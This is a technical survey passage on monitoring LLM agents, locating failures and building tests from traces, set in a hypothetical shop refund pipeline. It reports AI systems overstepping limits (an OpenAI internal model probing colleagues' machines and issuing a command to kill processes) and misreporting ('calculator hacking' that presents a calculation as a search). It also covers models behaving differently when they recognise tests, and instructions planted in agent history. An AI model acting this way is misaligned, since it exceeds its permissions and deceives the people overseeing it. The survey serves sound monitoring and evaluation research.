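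Nobody knows the two probabilities, so a simple classifier estimates them from past runs. At each step it gives the probability $\hat{g}_t$ that a run with these scores will succeed. If $\hat{\pi}$ is the overall success rate, then

$$M_t \approx \frac{1-\hat{g}_t}{\hat{g}_t} \cdot \frac{\hat{\pi}}{1-\hat{\pi}}$$

In the refund pipeline, $\hat{\pi}$ is 0.9. $M_t$ is 3 when the estimated chance of success falls to 75%, and 10 when that chance falls to about 47%.

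Estimation errors could break the guarantee, so Sadhuka and colleagues calibrate the threshold on a separate set of successful runs instead of using 10. They record the highest $M_t$ in each run and choose a threshold that few of the runs exceed, with a margin for the limited sample. With their settings, a 10% false-alarm limit requires at least 49 successful runs and a 5% limit requires at least 116. With fewer runs, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. The shop completes enough successful runs in a day, but someone has to grade them. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, so it could fail once subscription requests start arriving.

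On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, the test caught 78% of failed runs and stopped 31% of successful ones, within the 40% limit. Stopping runs based on raw scores caught 84% of failed runs but also stopped 60% of successful ones. A calibrated threshold on the raw scores, without the ratio, stopped only 12% of successful runs but caught just 36% of failed ones. The test would be unusable in the refund pipeline at these rates, because it would stop 56 good runs a day to catch about 16 bad ones.

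On the MATH dataset, early stopping was also only slightly better than skipping problems at random. The agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would, on average, keep 84% of the accuracy for about the same number of tokens. All six datasets consist of mathematics or question answering, where a failed run wastes computing time but doesn't cause outside harm, such as a mistaken payment.

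### Rules about the order of actions

Some faults are certain long before the run ends. If the decision agent must read an order before issuing a refund, a refund issued without reading it breaks that rule, whatever the agent does later. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) explains that runtime verification checks a system's behavior against such rules while the system runs, instead of trying to prove in advance that it will always obey them.

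To check that the agent reads the order before issuing a refund, a program can use a state machine, which is a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. The machine starts in "not read" and moves to "read" when the lookup succeeds. A refund call in the "not read" state violates the rule. The program can't detect a violation of a rule such as "every customer eventually gets a reply" during a run, because the agent could still reply later. The shop would have to add a deadline, such as one hour.

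Predictive versions of runtime verification use a model of the system to reach a verdict earlier. Ferrando suggests that language models could propose likely next events and translate written policies into formal rules, with the final verdict still coming from the formal monitor. His paper sets out a research program and contains no experiments.

Huang and colleagues applied five rules to 359 recorded retail runs from tau2-bench. One rule required the agent to retrieve the order first and to send refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. Six of the 265 runs that had passed the benchmark broke this rule. In all, 21 successful runs broke at least one rule, so the rules exposed faults that the outcome check had missed. But only 19 of the 94 failed runs broke any rule, which means these rules alone would have missed about four in five failures.

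Rules work better when the task allows an exact check. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* compared its learned monitor with two checks, one that recalculates a stated total from the tool results and one that confirms the agent made every required call. Together, the checks caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the learned monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 healthy runs. The checks were designed with knowledge of those failures, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93%, again without a false alarm. A third check compares each tool result with the formats the tool can return. In the refund pipeline, a rule that prices must have two decimal places would have flagged the 4500 as soon as it arrived.

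*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, developed at the bank Barclays, that combines rules with learned baselines. In one of its state machines, a request for a bank transfer leads to a "pending approval" state, and the machine reports a violation if no manager approves within 60 seconds. The harness would have to hold the money during that time, or the alarm would come after the transfer.

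The baselines depend on the agent's goal. An agent that looks up far more orders than usual may be malfunctioning, or it may have been given a stock report to write. MI9 therefore records, for each goal, how often the agent uses each tool and in what order events occur. It compares the baseline distribution $p$ with recent behavior $q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

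With base-2 logarithms, this measure is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If an agent declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only when the agent's behavior and outside information support the change. This method suits long sessions better, because a short refund run contains too few events for a reliable comparison.

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 only on synthetic runs. Gemini models wrote the 1,033 scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of the violations, compared with 93.98% for OpenTelemetry combined with a rule engine. The reported false-positive rate of 0.0121% is the number of false positives divided by the number of detections, so it doesn't show how often MI9 would raise an alarm on a healthy run. The scenarios also relied on internal events, such as changes of goal, that MI9 is built to record and the competing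 tools are not. The test gives little indication of how MI9 would perform with real agents.

### What to do after an alarm

The harness can respond in several ways, and the cost of a false alarm differs for each:

| Response | In the refund pipeline | If the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | A reviewer sees the trace while the run continues | The reviewer loses a few minutes |
| Pause | The harness holds the next tool call | The customer waits |
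| Restrict | The decision agent can read orders but not issue refunds | The run can't finish until someone lifts the limit |
| Undo | The harness returns to an earlier step and tries again | The run costs more and may end worse |
| Hand over | An employee decides the case | The shop loses the benefit of automation for that case |

A shop could therefore use a sensitive threshold for warnings and a stricter one for handing over cases.

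Stopping the agent can also do harm. If the harness ends a run between the refund and the letter, the customer gets money without an explanation, and a restart from the beginning might issue the refund twice. MI9 avoids this with four levels of containment. At the first, the agent keeps working under closer observation, and humans check risky decisions. At the second, it may finish its current task but not start new plans. The third removes tools or makes them read-only, and the fourth moves the agent to an isolated environment where tools return realistic answers but have no effect. Wang and colleagues reserve termination for critical violations that these levels fail to contain.

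Deleting the last ten messages from an agent's history doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) calls a write (an action that changes something outside the agent) irreversible if the agent has no operation that restores the earlier state from the information it has at that moment. For example, if the decision agent overwrites a customer's address without having read the old one, the write is irreversible because the agent doesn't know which address to restore, even though the database would accept it.

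The right response to drift depends on what the agent did and why. If it only read things and the cause was a passing mistake, rolling the agent back to an earlier point in its history is enough. If the cause is still there, such as a customer's message with a hidden instruction, the agent will read it again, so it also needs a warning. If the agent wrote anything, rolling it back can't repair the damage by itself.

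The recovery system needs a separate detector to supply a suspected point of drift. A small language model then works backwards through the trace from that point. It checks whether each step served the task, lists any writes, and consults the tools' documentation to see which writes are reversible. It stops after finding several sound steps in a row, then chooses between a rollback and a report to a person. The current version rolls back only if the drifting steps contained no writes, so it doesn't reverse even the writes it considers reversible.

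El Hamraoui and colleagues tested rollback on 40 AppWorld tasks by inserting a malicious instruction into the history of a GPT-4o agent. In the experiment where the inserted task only read data, the agent completed 35% of its original tasks without the instruction, none with it, and 27.5% after a trained two-billion-parameter model handled recovery. With GPT-4o handling recovery, it completed 32.5%, or two more tasks. The undisturbed agent's score varied by about three tasks between experiments, so the test can't show which recovery model is better. The test also didn't include drift that involves writing data, the kind that matters most for refunds. The work adds a procedure for deciding when a rollback is safe, but that procedure still depends on a good detector.

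A rollback works better if the agent is told which check failed. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, rerunning the last part repaired 16% of wrong runs. Telling the agent which check had failed raised this to 45%, and overall task success rose from 52% to 73%. Adding the details of the error, which often included the correct total, was no better, at 36%. Repeating a step doesn't help when the tool is broken, because the agent gets the same bad result.

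An early action can also make a later one impossible. In one of the retail tasks that Huang and colleagues analyzed, the customer preferred exchanging a pair of boots to returning them if the agent couldn't do both. In the failed run, the agent tried the return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. For the refund pipeline, the best place for a check is just before the payment call, when the harness has nearly the whole trace and nothing irreversible has happened.

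### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that the company has used. Earlier that year, employees had limited access to an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not revealed, so OpenAI paused access and added safeguards, including a monitor that looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor reviews the whole trajectory because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would approve.

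The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews it and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but the person deciding whether to continue wants the task finished. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low severity. In one miss, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop. This did no harm only because the command happened to time out, so the low rating reflects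 the outcome more than the potential damage.

OpenAI doesn't say what share of sessions the monitor covers, how many alerts it raises or how many are false. It notes that a replay may not reproduce the original behavior, because the model acts partly at random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. The account shows that a monitor can pause long-running agents in daily use, but outsiders can't calculate detection or false-alarm rates from it.

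## Finding the agent and the step where a failure began

Once the shop knows that refunds are going wrong, it has to work out which part of the pipeline to repair. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run.

### Two definitions of the responsible step

In the cents fault, the lookup tool returns 4500 for a broken $45 lamp, the decision agent asks for the lamp back, and the reply agent writes the letter. The decision agent makes the wrong choice and the error becomes visible in the letter, but the fault is in the lookup tool.

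Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the responsible step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have rescued the run. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run with step $t$ corrected, where the earlier steps stay the same and the later ones adapt to the correction. With $R = 1$ for success, the step is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : R(\tau) = 0 \ \text{and}\ R(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\,\}$$

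Correcting only the letter wouldn't help, because it would promise a refund that nobody had issued. Correcting either the price or the decision would fix the run. The price lookup came first, so it is the responsible step.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. When the decision agent received the 4500, it could still have doubted that a lamp costs so much and checked the catalog. If the reply agent can't overrule a decision, failure became inevitable when the decision agent asked for the lamp back. The definition also takes each agent's role into account. If the shop had an agent assigned to check prices and it let the 4500 through, that agent would be responsible for the failure.

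Until failure becomes inevitable, the run can still succeed, so correcting the step that made failure inevitable would also rescue the run. The rescue definition therefore picks either the same step as the inevitability definition or an earlier one. In the refund pipeline, the rescue definition leads to repairing the tool and the inevitability definition leads to adding a plausibility check to the decision agent, and the shop might want both.

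### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems that answered research questions. A program assembled most of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and each was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

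The study compared three procedures for a language model that reads such a log:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Halving: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats the question on that half until one step remains.

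In the refund log, a model reading step by step might accept 4500 as a valid price and not report an error until it reaches the decision agent. A model that reads the whole log can compare the price with the lamp and the letter, but in a long log it may lose track of the exact step where the error began.

The results fit this pattern. With GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, compared with 20.6% for random guessing. Reading step by step identified the right step in 14.2% of cases, compared with 11.6% for guessing. The procedures were therefore useful for finding agents but hardly for finding steps. These are early results with a 2024 model, and all the figures average over short and long logs, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

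Even inaccurate attributions can narrow a search. On the long logs, the all-at-once reader came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time. All three procedures also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. The cents fault produces 20 wrong letters a day, so the shop could count how often a method picks each agent. If the method were right half the time and spread its mistakes evenly, the lookup agent would soon have the highest count. But the count would be misleading if the method kept picking the decision agent because that agent's mistake is easier to see.

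### What newer methods achieve

Models from 2026 do much better without any special procedure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompted five of them directly on Who&When logs. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on short logs, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on long logs, at 39.3%.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) reached similar step accuracy with the older GPT-4o by changing how the model reads the log. The method starts where the failure becomes visible and works backwards, linking each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. In the refund pipeline, it would trace the letter to the decision, the decision to the price and the price to the lookup. It then follows these links forward and marks where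 an error entered, where agents passed it on and where one corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The two searches propose up to four candidate steps, and the model picks the one whose correction it predicts would have made the run succeed.

| Method on Who&When | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
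|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, all at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o, error propagation | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The comparison is rough. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a subset of 63 short and 28 long logs, in which case one more correct answer on a long log would raise the long-log score by 3.6 percentage points. Liao and colleagues' method also includes rules for assigning responsibility, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out. These rules may help it match this benchmark's labels without helping as much elsewhere. Three newer open-weight models scored lower than GPT-4o with the same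 method, which suggests that the method's prompts suit GPT-4o best.

Small models trained for the task can be fairly accurate on familiar data but lose much of that accuracy on new data. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a network that represents each step together with the steps before and after it and the record of the agent that took it. On TracerTraj, the benchmark it was trained for, the network identified the responsible agent in 81.0% of failures and the step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, it identified the agent in 45.7% and the step in 20.1%. Random guessing would find the step in about 14% of those logs. The network's predictions were more useful when added to the prompt of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where they raised that model's step accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

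Training requires many labeled failures, and expert labels are scarce. *CatchBench* (2026) lists several expert-labeled collections with only 170 to 204 failed runs each. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, avoids this limit by planting errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted one error into each successful run and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed, so they knew where each failure began.

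However, planted errors can leave clues that real ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that judges trained on labels from planted errors had learned to detect where one agent's reasoning stopped. These judges scored 41 points higher than GPT-4.1, but their scores fell by as many as 99 points when the agent's reasoning about the task continued past the usual stopping place. Any trained method could have a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models. With one Qwen model, the classifiers found the step where the failure began in 47.6% of short logs, against 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that the model encodes the answer but doesn't output it. But the classifiers were trained on the benchmark's labels and the prompted model was not, so some of the gain may come from patterns in where the benchmark's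 failures occur.

### What the full record adds

Who&When contains the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. For their own benchmark, TraceElephant, they recorded 220 failed runs of three systems in full, including each agent's instructions, the messages it could see, the tool logs and the system's design.

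When GPT-4o read and searched the trace, the full record raised agent accuracy from 54% to 66% and step accuracy from 17% to 30%. The abstract's gain of "up to 76%" is the relative improvement in step accuracy. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, so the inputs account for most of that gain.

In the refund pipeline, if the log contains only the lookup agent's message, "order 5512, price 4500", operators can't tell whether the tool returned the wrong number or the agent dropped a decimal point while copying it. The recorded tool result, which was the agent's input, shows which happened. Operators who don't record message content lose this evidence.

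Early errors remained hard to find even with the full record. In the Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% when the failure began in the first third of the run and 52% when it began in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until much later, whereas a late mistake often contradicts something close to it in the record.

### Why experts disagree

All these accuracies measure agreement with human labels, but people often disagree about where a failure began. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of the right approach. For example, an expert who expects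 an agent to search the web first will call it a mistake to start by writing code, while another will accept it.

Disagreement is especially likely when several faults would each have been enough to cause the failure. Suppose the customer with the broken $45 lamp writes on day 40, after the shop has extended its refund window to 60 days. The lookup tool returns 4500, and the decision agent still uses the old 30-day rule. If only the price were corrected, the agent would refuse the refund because of the date, and if only the window were corrected, it would ask for the lamp back because of the price. Neither correction alone prevents the failure, so one expert may blame the lookup because it came first and another may blame the decision agent. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the lookup is the answer only because the definition allows the later steps to become correct too.

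A precise question reduces disagreement about where a failure began. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to name one agent and one step under a written definition. Before discussing their differences, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. This agreement is respectable but imperfect, so a method that disagrees with such a label may still have found a valid place for a repair.

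In and colleagues therefore ranked steps by how many experts had marked them and compared this ranking with one built from several model answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, single models scored 0.29 to 0.44 on long logs, and random guessing scored 0.13. Combining three different models raised the score to between 0.48 and 0.50, so the shop may learn more by asking different models than by asking one model three times. In and colleagues also conclude that earlier studies found low accuracy because of their benchmarks, not the models. That conclusion is too strong, because they changed the labels, the scoring and most of the models at the same time.

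### Running the case again

An explanation based only on the log can be plausible and still wrong, because nobody has observed what would have happened if the suspected step had been correct. In a counterfactual rerun, the operator tests the explanation by restoring the run to that step, correcting it, and letting the agents continue to the end.

Agents behave partly at random, so one rescued rerun proves little. The operator also needs reruns from the same point without the correction. The effect of step $t$ is then

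$$E_t = P(R = 1 \mid t\ \text{corrected}) - P(R = 1 \mid t\ \text{unchanged})$$

If nine of ten reruns succeed with a price of 45.00 and one of ten succeeds with 4500, the estimated effect on the success rate is 0.8. When two faults are each enough to cause failure, correcting one at a time shows almost no effect, so the operator has to correct both together. The reruns need a simulated payment tool and a copy of the database as it was during the original run, or the test could issue real refunds.

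A rerun can succeed even if the corrected step wasn't the source of the failure. Replacing the decision agent's output with the right decision would make the run succeed no matter what had gone wrong earlier. So the operator has to test earlier steps too, and the correction should remove only the suspected fault without supplying the answer.

Published tests of reruns are still limited. Chen and colleagues had a model propose up to three candidate steps, restarted the run at each with guidance on avoiding the suspected mistake, and watched the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 cases. They watched only three steps because many failures came from the system's design, so even a good correction might not lead to success. The experiment therefore measured local improvement in the agent's behavior without testing whether the run would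 have succeeded.

Liao and colleagues call the last stage of their method counterfactual verification, but they only have a model predict what a repair would do, without rerunning anything. The labels in Who&When also rest on experts' judgment, although they are defined in terms of an intervention. *ReplayRCA* (2026) instead scores a diagnosis on what happens when the run is executed again, so a method no longer loses points for finding a different repair that works.

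### When the wrong agent gets the edit

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, that attempts to improve a system lack direction without a reliable diagnosis. They do not measure the harm caused by a wrong diagnosis, but the refund pipeline shows how such harm could arise.

Suppose the shop blames the decision agent for the cents fault and tells it to refund every broken item immediately, whatever the price. This corrects the 20 wrong letters a day. But if five customers a day report broken items that really cost more than $100, they now get refunds without first sending the items back, which breaks the shop's rules. Correct resolutions still rise from 160 to 175 a day, or from 80% to 87.5%, so the edit looks successful. If someone later repairs the lookup tool, the number stays at 175 instead of returning to 180, because the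 unnecessary instruction is still there.

Telling the decision agent to divide every price by 100 would restore all 180 correct resolutions at first. But once the tool returned dollars again, the agent would treat a $4,500 purchase as $45 and refund it without asking for the item back.

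## Turning traces into new evaluation scenarios

Once the shop has traced the wrong letters to the lookup tool, it needs a test that fails until the fault is repaired. The failed traces contain most of what the test needs, but each records a run against a database that has since changed, so the shop can't simply run it again.

### From 40 failed runs to one test

Suppose the shop grades all 200 requests on the first day of the fault and finds 40 wrong resolutions. It should keep these 40 traces and a few that ended correctly, such as those for broken items that actually cost more than $100. A pipeline that refunds everyone would score well on a suite that contained only cases where the customer deserved an immediate refund.

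The next step is to group the failures by cause. Twenty come from the cents fault and 20 are the pipeline's usual mistakes, but many of the letters look alike. A price in cents doesn't distinguish the two groups either, because every trace from that day contains one, including the 160 that ended correctly. The 20 runs that failed because of the cents fault all succeed when someone corrects the price and runs them again.

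From this group the shop picks the case of the customer with the broken $45 lamp and removes whatever isn't needed to reproduce the failure, a process that software testers call delta debugging. It can cut her question about a gift card, and it can cut the reply agent because the wrong decision comes before the letter. Agents act partly at random, so after each cut the shop runs the shortened case several times and restores the missing part if the failure disappears. The shop has to keep the tool's raw answer, because a test that began with the price already in the decision agent's text would skip the code between the tool and the agent, where the shop may want to put the repair.

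The shop then has to rebuild the data that the agents saw. The lamp had arrived 12 days before the customer wrote, and refunds are limited to 30 days, so a test that used the real date would start to fail within three weeks, whatever the price. *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* (Vashisht, Hu and Yang, 2026) describes how the delivery company DoorDash handles this for an agent that serves merchants. Past sales no longer change, so a test about them sets the clock to the original date and queries the real records. Menu prices can change, so a test that looks them up stores the answer that the tool gave at the time. For a tool that writes data, the test prepares a starting state, lets the agent act, and reads the resulting state. The lamp test combines these methods, with a fixed date, a stored answer of 4500 from the lookup tool, and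 a test ledger showing that the customer paid $45.00.

This works only for the tools that someone expected the agent to call. In DoorDash's system, any other call reaches live data, and the result looks like an ordinary wrong answer. If a new version of the decision agent checks the shop's catalog before deciding, the test needs a catalog too. The simulated tools in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) store answers for several combinations of arguments, which gives an agent some freedom to take a different route.

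An agent passes the lamp scenario if the ledger shows exactly one refund of $45.00 and the shop hasn't asked for the lamp back. The condition doesn't prescribe an order of tool calls, so an agent that checks the catalog first can still pass. A condition can easily check too little. In a sample case from DoorDash, a merchant asks for a line chart of daily revenue over one week, but the listed check tests only for the week's total, $352.28. An answer with the right total and no chart would pass.

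Before adding the case to its suite, the shop runs it ten times with each price, as in a counterfactual rerun. If nearly all 20 runs fail, something in the rebuilt data is wrong.

Last, the shop replaces the customer's name, address and order number with invented ones and runs the case again, because a replacement can remove the failure or cause a new one. The other 19 traces don't become tests. If the shop added all 20 to a suite of 100 cases, this one fault would account for a sixth of the score. The finished test looks like this:

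```
case      broken item, price in cents (20 failures a day)
date      12 days after delivery
request   order 90017, lamp arrived broken
get_order returns price 4500, refunded 0
ledger    order 90017: paid 45.00, refunded 0.00
pass if   ledger shows exactly one refund, of 45.00
          and no return request exists for order 90017
repeat    10 runs
```

### Varying the case

A bad repair can easily pass a single test. The shop therefore adds two variants whose right answers differ from the lamp's. In one, the broken item is a $180 coffee machine and the tool returns 18000. In the other, someone has repaired the tool, so it returns 450.00 for a broken $450 desk. In both variants, the customer has to send the item back before getting a refund.

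| Harness | Lamp, 4500 | Coffee machine, 18000 | Desk, 450.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Told to refund every broken item at once | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Told to divide every price by 100 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Converts only prices without decimals | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The lamp alone would have approved both of the bad instructions.

Naik and colleagues vary their cases more systematically, by changing what the tools return. They start with a case in which everything works. Then they bury the answer in irrelevant data, replace it with an error, return several plausible matches, hide an instruction in a text field, or leave out some of the data. In the refund pipeline, several matches might mean that the customer has ordered two lamps, and the agent should ask which one broke. Because these changes alter what the agent should do, Naik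 and colleagues regenerate the expected tool calls and grading criteria after each one.

Variation can also go too far for this purpose. In *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), agents turn existing test questions into harder ones. After two rounds, a question about the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper had become a calculus problem about the best shape for metal containers. That is useful when a benchmark has become too easy for strong models, but a shop that varied its lamp test so freely would no longer be testing for the cents fault.

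### How many generated cases survive

Guo and colleagues' system, TRACE, validates a task by reproducing its solution. An agent explores the web or runs code, records every step, and then writes a question that the recorded steps answer. A validator repeats each tool call, compares the result with the record, and checks the logic of the whole solution. Finally, a solver that hasn't seen the record tries the task, and TRACE rejects the task if the solver reliably succeeds.

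This last filter removed 42 tasks in each of two rounds. According to the paper's text, 123 of 165 tasks survived the first round and 73 of 115 survived the second, but the reported accuracies fit 73 and 69 surviving tasks, so the rejection rate is between 25% and 38%. GPT-5-Mini scored 45.5% on the original questions and 26.0% on the first round of new ones. Part of that drop may come from faulty tasks, because a task with a wrong answer key always survives a filter that rejects solved tasks. The same Qwen model proposed, wrote and validated the tasks, and Guo and colleagues didn't have people review them all. The filter would also be wrong for the shop, which wants a repaired pipeline to pass the lamp test every time.

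The other two systems use human reviewers. Naik and colleagues checked each case automatically, ran it with agents based on three models, and kept it only if at least two reviewers had independently approved it. They used the reviewers' objections to improve the generator over three cycles and ended with 580 cases, 182 of them with altered tool responses. They excluded any case with several equally good solutions, which makes grading more reliable but leaves out a common kind of real work. At DoorDash, an agent first has to answer its own question with real tool calls. If the calls don't finish or the answer doesn't follow from them, the system discards the attempt and tries again with other data. A person then reviews every remaining case, and the final dataset has 597. Neither account of the review process gives a rejection rate.

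TRACE starts from benchmark questions, Naik and colleagues' system from an agent's instructions and tools, and Vashisht and colleagues' system from a list of skills and current merchant data. None of the three starts from failures in live traffic, so their figures can't be used to estimate how many of the shop's 40 failed traces would become good tests. OpenAI did start from real failures when it turned the unwanted actions of its long-running internal model into tests. It reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behavior in production, but it was also rebuilding its safeguards at the time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tests.

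### From traces to code changes

OpenAI's worked example for developers connects such tests to repairs. In it, an agent acts as a financial analyst reviewing a fictional company before an acquisition. The company's files contain deliberate contradictions. For example, a board presentation gives annual recurring revenue as $43.0 million, while the finance department's controlled figure is $36.9 million.

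The agent answers questions in five recorded runs. If a person or the model comments that the agent relied on the board's figure, that comment could become a test that requires the finance figure. The tests run in Promptfoo. A program called HALO then ranks possible harness changes and writes them, with the evidence for each, into a file for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. OpenAI estimates that the steps up to creating that file take about 20 minutes.

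Five runs on invented data show that the parts work together, but they don't show that the resulting edits are good. By default, the same model, GPT-5.5, acts as the analyst, comments on the traces, writes the tests, grades them and ranks the changes. If it didn't flag a $4,500 lamp as strange when acting as the analyst, it might not flag it as a critic either. The human comments are the main protection against that.

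### Replaying ordinary traffic

A test suite built from known failures shows whether old problems have returned, but not how often a new version will fail on ordinary requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI estimated this rate by replaying random samples of ChatGPT traffic. They cut off conversations with one model after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. An LLM judge then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in the replies. After the new model's release, they applied the same judge to its real traffic and compared the rates. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

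OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For half of the predictions, the real rate was within that factor of the forecast, for example between about 7 and 15 cases per 100,000 replies for a forecast of 10. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases.

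For some kinds of misbehavior, Williams and colleagues could compare the replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user messages that had previously led to misbehavior. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 92% of these cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 54%, barely better than chance. The challenging prompts are the closest equivalent to a suite of converted failures, so the shop shouldn't expect its own suite to predict the overall success rate.

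A forecast of no change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate than that forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. It did better where rates changed, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. This rules out mismatched user messages as a cause, so any remaining gap must come from differences between the replay and the live system. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

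The shop could run the same check. Suppose it replays last week's requests through the current pipeline, which gets 90% right, although only 80% were right in live use. The cause could be a test copy of the lookup tool that still returns dollars. Until someone finds the cause, the replay's forecasts for a new version are unreliable.

Agents with many tools are harder to replay, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. This imitator could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then tried to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 49.5% of the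 time when the imitator had these resources and 11.6% of the time when it did not. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 served as both the imitator and the judge, so a different judge might still notice differences.

Replayed traffic also looks less like a test, which matters because a model may behave better when it recognizes one. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.4% of real ones as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of those from conventional test suites. It relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In the refund pipeline, invented customers named "Test User" would probably also lead a model to recognize a test.

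These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue an older model's conversation and might notice the difference in style, which this comparison doesn't measure. In the same study, the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in up to 26.8% of runs on alignment test suites. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, also uses such mentions as a signal but warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

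### Failures that the suite doesn't contain

Tests made from traces cover only failures that someone noticed. Customers complain when the shop wrongly refuses a refund, but seldom when it pays them too much. A suite built from complaints would therefore contain many wrongful refusals and few overpayments, and the edits that scored best on it might make the pipeline too generous. Adding failures from the random sample of graded runs partly corrects this imbalance. OpenAI also uses AI judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to check whether the model had done something wrong, then groups the findings by theme. This can uncover failures that nobody reported, but not failures that please the user.

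Rare failures may be missing even from a random sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If the shop replays a month of traffic (6,000 requests), a failure that occurs in one in 10,000 requests has a 55% chance of not appearing.

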